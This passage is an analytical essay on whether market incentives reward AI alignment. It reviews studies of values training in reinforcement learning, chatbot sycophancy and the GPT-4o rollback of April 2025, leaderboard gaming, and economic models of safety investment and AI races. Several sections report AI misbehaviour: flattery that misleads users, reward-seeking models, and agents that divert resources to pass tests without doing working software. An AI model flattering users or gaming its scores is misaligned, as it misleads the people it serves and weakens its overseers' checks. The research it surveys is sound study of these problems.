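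*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, turns this reasoning into a general framework. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it on several real training set-ups. Measurements like these could show whether variety in training environments favours reward-seeking in real models as it does in the toy model. Genuinely trying to do what the user wants also works in many environments, so variety alone may not determine which of the two traits training favours. The outcome also depends heavily on how often the grader rewards something the user would not want.

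### Five per cent of the training

Developers can also train for values during reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained two models from the same starting point with the same computing power. One got only the standard mixture of tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of the mixture with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one conversation, a warehouse director wants brighter lights on 620 robots within 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids updating the whole fleet just for appearances.

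The second model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests that other people had built, including tests of deception and cheating, and significantly worse on 3. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. It also did better on 9 of 10 tests of health and mental-health advice, which customers would presumably pay for. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. They got much weaker results on other models, perhaps because their data were not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

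This is a fairer test than most because computing power was held equal, so the model had to give up some ordinary training to make room for the conversations. But the 53 tests are about alignment and health, so they don't measure what the missing 5% would have added in maths or code. A reward-seeking model could also score well on them without changing its aims, if it had learned from the new conversations that graders like honesty. But Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model was harder to steer into bad behaviour with hostile prompts or harmful further training, which is some evidence of a deeper change.

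### A test that would settle it

A developer could settle most of this by combining the two OpenAI experiments. It would train copies of one base model with equal computing power, one entirely on capability and the others with 5% of the training given to helpfulness, refusals or honesty. It would repeat this at three or four model sizes, since results from small models have been misleading before. It would then compare the versions on real customer tasks and express any loss as the extra computing power needed to make it up, as Leike suggests. It would need separate scores for tasks that an honest agent ought to fail and for calibration, because extra attempts don't restore calibration.

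If training for values reduces overall capability, the version trained only on capability will do better on customers' work, and its lead will last as models grow. If value learning improves capability enough to make up for the training it takes, the capability-only version will do no better at the larger sizes, and any remaining loss from training for values will come mainly from refusals.

The developer would then give every version the two sets of invented documents. If honesty training has changed what the model aims at, the model should keep its promises however the documents describe the grader. If it breaks them when it believes the grader rewards only finishing the job, then the 5% was low because the training changed very little about what the model aims at. OpenAI has the snapshots, conversations and documents to run this test now.

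## Whether chatbot users reward help or approval

Preference training gives people more of whatever they reward. A programmer who asks a chatbot for a function can run it to see whether it works, but a man who asks whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding has no similar way to test the answer. If he presses the thumbs-up button, he may be rewarding good advice, or he may just be pleased to hear that he did nothing wrong. The optimists say that helpfulness sells, and whether they are right depends partly on how often users reward approval instead of good advice.

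### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. The researchers also examined five AI assistants. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that they looked for answers that matched the user's views, gave way to the user on matters of fact or copied the user's mistakes.

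Even a weak preference for flattery among labellers can make a model flatter much more often. Suppose labellers pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. If the starting model flatters half the time, training against this reward multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. The trained model flatters 88% of the time with a $\beta$ of 0.1, and 98% of the time with a $\beta$ of 0.05. In practice developers combine several rewards, some of which penalise flattery, so the outcome depends on how much weight each one gets.

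### Advice about real quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that users like approval. The researchers first tested eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. In one case described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

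Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with GPT-4o over eight turns. Half got a version that took their side, and the other half got one that didn't. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the approving version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

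Another 1,605 people read about a quarrel and imagined themselves as the person in the wrong. Approval changed their judgement even more, by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. These effects did not depend on whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or on whether participants thought a person had written it. Participants often described the approving model as objective or fair, so they may have thought they were rewarding good advice.

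The results are weaker evidence of what customers want than they first appear. According to an earlier version of the work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of GPT-4o in the live conversations had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. People therefore preferred an assistant that always defended them to one that always condemned them, and a good adviser would do neither. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and they found that people often read a neutral reply as approval.

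### Approval against milder alternatives

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with each of three unlabelled assistants, one approving, one neutral and one challenging, in random order. When asked which one they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the approving assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

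These people clearly preferred approval, but they may not have been making a mistake. People talk to friends partly to feel understood, and someone might endorse that desire on reflection. The same researchers also ran a three-week study in which people talked to an assigned assistant about personal matters. People with the approving assistant found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, and felt better afterwards. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, and their general well-being didn't differ. A company that looked only at ratings of the conversations would miss the difference in social satisfaction.

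If users wanted as much approval as possible, they would prefer an assistant more sycophantic than today's. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, the "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, and the other two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The researchers measured how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

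| Version | Right answers after repeated challenge | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

On knowledge questions, when nobody disputed the model's answers, all four versions scored 53–54%, so the instructions changed only how the model handled disagreement. Users preferred the ordinary version to the objective one, but making it more sycophantic didn't raise its ratings. They never saw the accuracy test, so they weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. The objective version may have been less warm as well as less agreeable, and Naveed and Fain can't tell which difference users disliked.

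The strongest evidence against a market for ever more flattery comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In its experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary AI system, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary system was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and the more sycophantic system was 59 points more likely.

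Participants found the more sycophantic system less useful and less enjoyable. Weaker evidence suggests they were also less willing to use it again, in a choice that could affect a later decision. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. They suggest that existing models may already offer about as much approval as people want.

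Their other main result also complicates the claim that sycophancy is harmful. Talking to the ordinary system brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, whereas 82% of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected it to push people apart. The system's arguments were slanted but contained information that people hadn't considered. A somewhat sycophantic assistant can therefore leave people better informed than no assistant, and a less sycophantic one might do even better.

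Smaller studies also find that people dislike excessive approval. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about a thousand people critical to effusive replies to workplace and personal conflicts. Trust and perceived competence were highest for replies in the middle of that range. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports an experiment with 224 people in which agreement raised trust when the assistant's tone was neutral but lowered it when the assistant also paid compliments, apparently because the combination seemed insincere.

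Together, these experiments suggest that companies gain from keeping their chatbots about as agreeable as they are now and lose if they make them much more agreeable. This is better than the simplest version of the third view implies, but not quite what the optimists predicted, because users in Naveed and Fain's study preferred a model that gave up many of its right answers under pressure to one that kept more of them.

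### When users can check the answer

People can quickly stop relying on a chatbot that always agrees with them on factual questions. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) had 100 people answer three questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half were given ordinary ChatGPT, and half were given a version that always agreed with them. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it after that. Of the 50 people given ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 given the agreeable version.

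Carro also told half of each group the right answer after each question. Among people using the agreeable version, trust fell significantly in those told the answers and didn't change significantly in the rest. Even so, of the 16 people who followed it throughout without being told the answers, 15 said afterwards that its replies weren't reliable or accurate. The flattery was deliberately exaggerated, which would have made it easier to spot than flattery from a commercial chatbot.

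Users' ability to check a result depends on their experience as well as the task. Code usually supports the optimists' case because users can see whether it runs. But *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that novices debugging machine-learning programs performed poorly with a highly sycophantic assistant, which reinforced their misconceptions and led them to rely on it too much. It also found that most of them didn't notice the sycophancy. An experienced programmer would probably have caught the errors and switched to another tool. A beginner, who needs correction more, is in much the same position as the man who skipped his sister's wedding.

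Ratings from real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could lead users to believe something false, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. The most common severe cases, in which Claude might distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

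Sharma and colleagues also found some conversations in which harm seemed to have already happened. Users who had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory, still gave more thumbs-up than average, while those who had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values gave far fewer. Some in the second group had sent a partner a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. The method partly explains the difference, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign that a user belonged in the second group. Still, the difference fits the optimists' concession that markets punish failures buyers can see, since a person who has adopted a false belief doesn't know that anything has gone wrong.

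Warning people that a chatbot is sycophantic may not be enough to protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a study that recruited 2,800 people to discuss a personal dispute with a sycophantic model. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw the same warning with a description of the harm this can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them. A company that added such a warning might therefore lose some customers' good opinion without protecting them.

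### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

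OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that models had to pass before release, even though its published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy. Despite the testers' doubts, it chose to release the model because users had responded well.

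OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

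*The New York Times* later reported that, according to employees, users who tried the update before its release were also more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. If so, OpenAI could not have caught the problem by replacing thumbs-up ratings with short-term retention. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

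The release supports the third view, since OpenAI followed its users' approval and got a worse model. But the withdrawal supports the optimists, because many users complained and OpenAI reversed course without any regulator telling it to. It also added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking future releases over similar behaviour even when user tests look good. Christiano expected people to manage this sort of repair for a while. It worked quickly here because the flattery was so blatant, and a change half as large might have passed every test and stayed in the model.

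When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less warm GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Users protested again when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, although OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The protesters were defending the ordinary GPT-4o, not the version withdrawn in April 2025, so their reaction is better evidence of attachment to a familiar, warm model than of demand for extreme flattery.

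### Rankings by vote

Users' immediate preferences also affect companies' reputations through Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to fit reward models. The scores use a chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss.

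Leaving ties aside, a model that scores 100 points more than another should win 64% of their contests, while one that leads by 25 points should win only 54%. The *AI Index 2026*, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, found four companies within 25 points of each other, so a typical visitor would often prefer the lowest-ranked of the four.

When scores are this close, a small effect of style can change the order. If visitors choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, always giving the longer answer adds $400\log_{10}(0.55/0.45)$, or about 35 points. Arena's operators found in 2024 that length and formatting affect votes, with length mattering most, and began adjusting scores for them. They can count words and bullet points automatically, but adjusting for whether an answer told the visitor that his idea was good is much harder.

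Companies can also improve their scores without improving their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, which is most of the gap between the four companies in the *AI Index*.

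*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, and that even limited additional data could raise performance by up to 112% on a test set of similar prompts. These findings count against the view that the industry rewards only prediction, because companies evidently worked hard to learn what voters like. But a voter sees each answer once, straight after asking, so Arena rewards the answer that looks better at that moment.

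### What people would pay for

Ratings and votes cost users nothing, so they are weak evidence of what customers will buy. People often put truthfulness first when they say what they want from AI, and in an international survey by Coelho and Hale, which Naveed and Fain cite, they mentioned it more often than any other value. That doesn't show whether they would pay another two euros a month for it or give up some convenience.

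In *Demand for Conversational AI*, the economists Ash, Capozza and Galletta asked 1,989 Americans to choose between hypothetical chatbot services that differed in purpose, price, privacy, personalisation and other features. Purpose mattered most, though privacy and personalisation also affected demand. People were most interested in practical uses and least interested in romance, and making a service free raised interest less when its purpose was companionship. The preference for practical uses is encouraging for the optimists, because users can check results most easily in practical work. But respondents also thought that other people were more interested than they were, especially in the less popular uses, so some were probably embarrassed to admit an interest in AI companionship.

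*Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, a registered experiment planned for about 5,000 American adults, aims to estimate what people would pay for particular features. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for honesty. It would be hard to get a good one from hypothetical choices, because almost everyone will tick a box marked "honest", and the label doesn't convey what it's like to have an assistant tell you that your business plan won't work. The repeat-use choice in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is more informative because people made it after using the system and it could affect a later task, but no money changed hands.

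### Separating warmth from agreement

A better experiment would vary warmth and agreement separately, since most studies so far have changed both at once. A company could randomly assign new subscribers to one of four versions of the same model for six months: warm and agreeable, warm and candid, cool and agreeable, or cool and candid. Every version would cost the same and have the same knowledge. The company would record how much subscribers used the model and whether they renewed. It would need about 6,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in renewals from 80% to 78%.

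To learn whether people were paying for help rather than approval, the company would have to look at renewals and also return to the same conversations months later. For code and factual questions, it could check whether the answer was right. For advice, it could ask users whether they were glad they had followed it. If the advice was about a quarrel, the company could also, with permission, ask the other person how it turned out.

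If the optimists are right, the warm, candid version will keep at least as many subscribers as the warm, agreeable one, including among people who mainly want advice. In that case, users disliked the "objective" assistant mostly for its manner, which a company could fix without giving up accuracy. If the third view is right, the candid version will lose subscribers who want advice, even though more of them are later glad of what it told them, but it will do as well or better among people who can check its work. The trial should count people who pay for themselves separately from those whose employers pay, because an employer may see the code a chatbot produces but will rarely learn what it said about an employee's personal life.

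## Whether competing firms would supply enough value learning

A travel agency that puts a chatbot on its website usually rents the model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the customer will probably blame the agency. The agency can train the model further on its own conversations or pay the provider for a better-behaved model. How much of this work gets done depends on who pays for it and who gains, so customers may not get systems that do what they mean, even if they want them.

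Economists have modelled this choice and reached quite different answers, mainly because they disagree about who suffers when a system fails and whether taking care slows a firm down.

### One provider and several client firms

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much a profit-seeking provider and its clients would spend on safety. The paper uses "safety" to mean behaviour that further training can improve, such as avoiding toxic language and unqualified advice. Preference training is one way to improve such behaviour, so the results apply to an everyday kind of value learning.

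The provider first decides how much safety data to collect. Each client then bargains with it over a fee and decides how much safety data of its own to add. Finally, the clients decide how much to produce and compete for customers. At each step, everyone foresees the later ones.

A client's cost of producing one unit, including the cost of accidents, is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the effective amount of safety data and $a$ is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The penalty for imperfect training is $b$, and $\beta$ reflects how easily the model learns. Suppose $a$ is 0.2, $b$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The cost is 0.24 with 100 data points, 0.22 with 400 and 0.21 with 1,600. Each fourfold increase halves the part of the cost that training can remove, so the first 300 extra points save twice as much as the next 1,200.

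A client's own data are fully relevant to it because they describe its customers. The provider's data are less relevant to any one client, and 400 of the provider's data points might be only as useful as 20 of the client's own, but every client benefits from them.

### Why clients spend more than their industry would like

A travel agency that lowers its costs earns more on each booking and takes bookings from its rivals. The agency benefits from both gains, but for the industry as a whole, the rivals' losses offset much of the second. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than a cartel of agencies would.

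Under Tsoy's formulas, if four clients sell moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a small fall in one client's costs is worth twice as much to that client as to the industry. If each client chooses 400 effective data points, industry profit would be highest with about 252 each. When consumers' gains from cheaper goods are also counted, the best level is about 433, so the clients choose slightly too few. With closer substitutes (0.8), the clients would spend more than is best even by this broader measure.

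More competitors don't always produce more safety. If eight clients share the same market instead of four, each chooses about 308 points instead of 400, because each sells fewer units and so saves less from a lower cost per unit.

### Why the provider may spend too little

The provider pays for its data before it negotiates fees, and bargaining gives it only part of what the clients save. Suppose it gets half, through a subscription fee, and a data point costs the provider \$1 and a client \$20. With four clients, the industry would do best if the provider bought 1,600 points, which would save each client from buying 40 of its own. The provider buys only 400, which saves each client from buying 20. It spends \$1,200 less, but the clients spend \$1,600 more to make up the difference. They could all gain if the clients jointly paid the provider to buy more data, but each client bargains alone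 and prefers to let the others pay.

The provider's underinvestment wastes money in this example but causes no extra accidents, because the clients make up the shortfall and each still ends up with 400 effective points. In Tsoy's model, the provider's choice affects the accident rate only when the clients add no data of their own.

Clients probably can't make up for everything a provider leaves out. A travel agency can teach a chatbot its cancellation rules, but it can't rerun the capability training that may have taught the underlying model to produce whatever its grader rewards. Where only the provider can do the work, its underinvestment would lead to worse models as well as higher bills.

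Tsoy argues that adding rival providers would lower the fees but not change these investment levels, provided clients find it costly to switch. Moving existing legal liability from clients to the provider wouldn't change them either, because the provider would recover the cost through higher fees. New liability gives everyone more reason to prevent accidents, but also reduces the profits that pay for prevention. A legal minimum for safety raises investment if it exceeds what firms would otherwise choose, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

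### Harms that cost the firm nothing

In Tsoy's model, safety data are worth having because accidents damage a client's reputation or bring fines. Harm that falls on people outside the deal is an externality, and a profit-seeking firm leaves it out of its calculations. Suppose clients bear only an eighth of the harm from their accidents. The penalty $b$ in their calculations falls to an eighth of its full value, so they choose 100 data points instead of 400, and the avoidable harm per unit doubles.

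The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects firms to have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without consent, where much of the harm falls on the people depicted. Sycophancy may be a harder case, because the person it harms is often a satisfied customer. More competition would then give firms more reason to build chatbots that flatter their users.

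Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety data never make an AI model less useful, because more data only help the client find the cheapest balance between safety and usefulness. This is reasonable for training aimed at what customers want, but less convincing for refusals, which can drive customers away even when they are correct. In addition, safety costs firms money in the model but no time.

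### An agent that pursues a score

Tsoy treats failures as accidents that more data make rarer. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, considers AI agents that use their owners' resources for something else.

In Pinter's basic model, a firm gives an agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent devotes an amount $u$ to useful work and diverts an amount $d$ to raising a proxy score, for example by passing software tests without writing software that works. It gives weight to both the firm's expected profit and the score. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity. The agent stops diverting more when one more unit of capacity would add equally to both sides of

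$$m \times \Pi'(u) = \frac{\psi}{d_0 + d}$$

On the left, $\Pi'(u)$ is the profit from one more unit of useful work, and $m$ is the share of profit that people expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. The right side is what one more diverted unit adds to the agent's reward from the score. The parameter $d_0$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks as diversion increases, and a larger $\psi$ means the agent gives more weight to the score.

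Price changes limit how much capacity the agents divert. If agents everywhere divert more, firms produce less and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Cheaper labour and scarcer AI services make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to do more of it. Pinter's agents always do some useful work, because it becomes enormously profitable when there is very little of it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, by contrast, every unscored good ends up at its minimum.

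Shared risk weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that total diversion raises the probability of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. The disaster reduces profits but not the agent's score, because the agent keeps credit for tests it has already passed. As the disaster becomes more likely, the agent's choice depends less on profit and relatively more on the score.

Pinter illustrates this with deliberately stark numbers, including a disaster that destroys 99% of output. The balance condition then holds at three levels of diversion:

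| Capacity diverted | Profit from one more unit of useful work | Share of profit people expect to keep | Both multiplied | Gain from diverting one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.205 | 86% | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| 35% | 0.284 | 18% | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 87% | 1.048 | 2.3% | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Only the lowest and highest levels of diversion are stable. If agents expect slightly more than 35% diversion, they divert more than they expected, and as they keep revising their expectations, diversion rises to 87%. If they expect slightly less, the same process lowers it to 3%. Useful work is five times as profitable at 87% as at 3%, but people expect to keep only about a fortieth as large a share of the profit, so the restraint from prices is too weak to bring diversion back down. Pinter doesn't model how a real economy would move between the two levels.

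Agents with the wrong aims may also never act on them. In this example $\psi$ is 0.023. At 0.020 or below, the economy can settle at no diversion, because the score isn't worth the lost profit. Above about 0.027, only high diversion is possible. A small worsening of the agents' aims could therefore have little effect or a large one, depending on the starting value of $\psi$.

### Capacity or checking

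In Pinter's model, a firm choosing how much AI capacity to buy ignores its effect on wages and shared risk. When agents already divert some capacity and the risk feedback isn't too strong, firms buy too much. (With two industries the result can reverse, because expansion in one can make the other's useful work more valuable.)

In Pinter, firms can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that reduce the agent's interest in the score. Competing firms don't necessarily buy too few of these checks. If all firms check more, useful production grows and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the improvement. Without shared risk, people would be slightly better off if all firms checked a little less, but with shared risk, they could be better off with either less checking or more.

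Compared with what firms would choose for themselves, spending slightly less on capacity and slightly more on checking makes people better off. Useful output stays about the same at first, while agents divert less and disaster becomes less likely. Of the results in these models, this is the closest to the claim that companies spend too much on capability relative to value learning. The match is loose because capacity in Pinter's model means computing power, not skill at prediction, and because a hidden test can catch cheating without teaching an agent what anyone wants.

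### Numbers from language models

Which equilibrium is realistic depends on how strongly agents prefer the score to profit, how likely a disaster would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would survive it. Nobody has measured these quantities. Pinter asked four language models to estimate them, three times each, for an imaginary group of 10,000 software firms over one year. Each set of central answers implies only one equilibrium, in which agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity and the chance of disaster is 0.1% to 1.3%.

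This is weak evidence that prices will keep diversion low. Most of the models described agents' preferences by estimating how much capacity the agents would divert without shared risk, and those estimates ranged from 1% to 6.5%. Low diversion was therefore largely an input to the calculation. Adding shared risk raised it by at most 0.13 percentage points. The twelve answers also aren't independent, because the models learned from much of the same text, and any optimism in that text could affect them all.

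The answers are also less reassuring beyond the central estimates. The models' upper estimates of the chance of disaster at 10% diversion ranged from 8% to 30%. Two of the 36 scenarios they supplied imply disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter found one combination of values, within the ranges given in a single answer, that would allow three equilibria, though no model had proposed it. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory and suggests estimating the underlying model from data on how much capacity real agents divert.

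### When safety costs speed

Time matters most when one developer's success leaves little for the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of $n$ teams has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to every other team, where $e$ measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

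Suppose no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning, instead of watching a rival win, is worth $se$ to it. But the team also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

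or $s = 1$ if the formula gives more than that. Two teams with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$ choose complete safety, while five teams choose 0.4.

The chance of disaster when $\mu$ is 2 also depends on what the teams know:

| Each team knows | Two teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

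More rivals and more enmity both make disaster more likely in this model. Knowing the teams' capabilities does too, because a leader who sees a close rival has a reason to drop precautions, and a team that knows it is weak will take more risks. But adding teams can make the race safer when capability matters much more for winning than skipping precautions does and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be weak.

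The result depends heavily on the assumption that the developer with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In a real race, luck and customer loyalty also affect who wins, so a developer would gain less by skipping safety work.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more recent model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety instead of having fixed capabilities. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a firm that drops out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

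In this model, extra resources always speed up development, but they reduce the risk when there are few firms and raise it when there are many. A firm that convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach can lead its rivals to slow down too.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of even an enormous catastrophe may not deter firms from trying to be first. In a simplified version of the argument, being first is worth $V$ and being second is worth $S$. A catastrophe occurs with probability $p$, and every firm then loses $D$, whoever caused it. A firm's expected payoff is $V - pD$ if it is first and $S - pD$ if it is second. The difference is $V - S$, which does not depend on the size of the catastrophe. Tan proposes making the firm that causes the harm liable for it, or sharing the winner's prize.

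$D$ cancels only if the rival will go ahead whatever the firm does. If the rival would wait when the firm waits, the firm could avoid the catastrophe by waiting, and $D$ would matter again. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose before the race begins and both can stably hold back if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

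### Which assumptions make the difference

| | Who bears the harm | Whether buyers see quality | Whether safety slows the developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | The client firm | Yes, enough for accidents to cost the client | No | Clients spend more than is best for industry profit, and the provider may spend too little |
| Pinter | The owner, and everyone in a disaster | The owner knows the agent's aims but can't control its work | No | Diversion may be low or high, and firms favour capacity over checking |
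| Armstrong and colleagues | Everyone | Buyers play no part | Yes | Rivalry usually reduces safety |

Small changes to these assumptions can reverse the results. If accidents in Tsoy's model harmed only outsiders, clients would buy no safety data. If customers in the race model could recognise a safer system and preferred it strongly enough, safety would add to a team's score instead of reducing it, and teams would compete on safety. The optimists effectively assume that customers can recognise and reward helpfulness, with some justification, but it is much harder to assume that customers can tell whether a model would keep its promises when nobody was checking.

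Researchers could sample known AI failures and estimate how much of each loss fell on the deploying firm, the provider and everyone else. Tsoy's clients would represent the market fairly well if the deploying firm usually bore most of the loss. But if most of it usually fell on outsiders, firms would have much less reason to prevent such failures, however fiercely they competed.

It would also help to know how clients respond when a provider releases a safer model. Tsoy's formulas predict that clients who do their own safety training will cut it back until their accident rates are about the same as before. If accident rates fall instead, the clients had not been making up for the provider's neglect, and better incentives for providers would prevent harm. An experiment could test whether buyers respond to quality by giving a random half of a group of clients independently measured accident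 rates for rival models and tracking whether they switch or pay more.

In the race models, a developer's incentive to skip work on values depends mainly on how the time saved compares with its usual lead over its rivals. If skipping the work saves two weeks and the typical lead is six months, developers have little to gain from it. If the typical lead is also two weeks, the temptation is strong, but only if customers stay with whoever launched first, because a developer whose customers leave for a better model a month later gains very little by hurrying.

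## Where AI companies put their effort, and when they hold a model back

A company's budgets and release decisions are better evidence of its incentives than its statements about safety, because chips used for one project aren't available for another at the same time, and an unreleased model earns nothing. But each decision can have several motives. A company may delay a model because it fears losing customers, being sued or looking careless, or because its staff think releasing it would be wrong.

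### OpenAI's record of prediction

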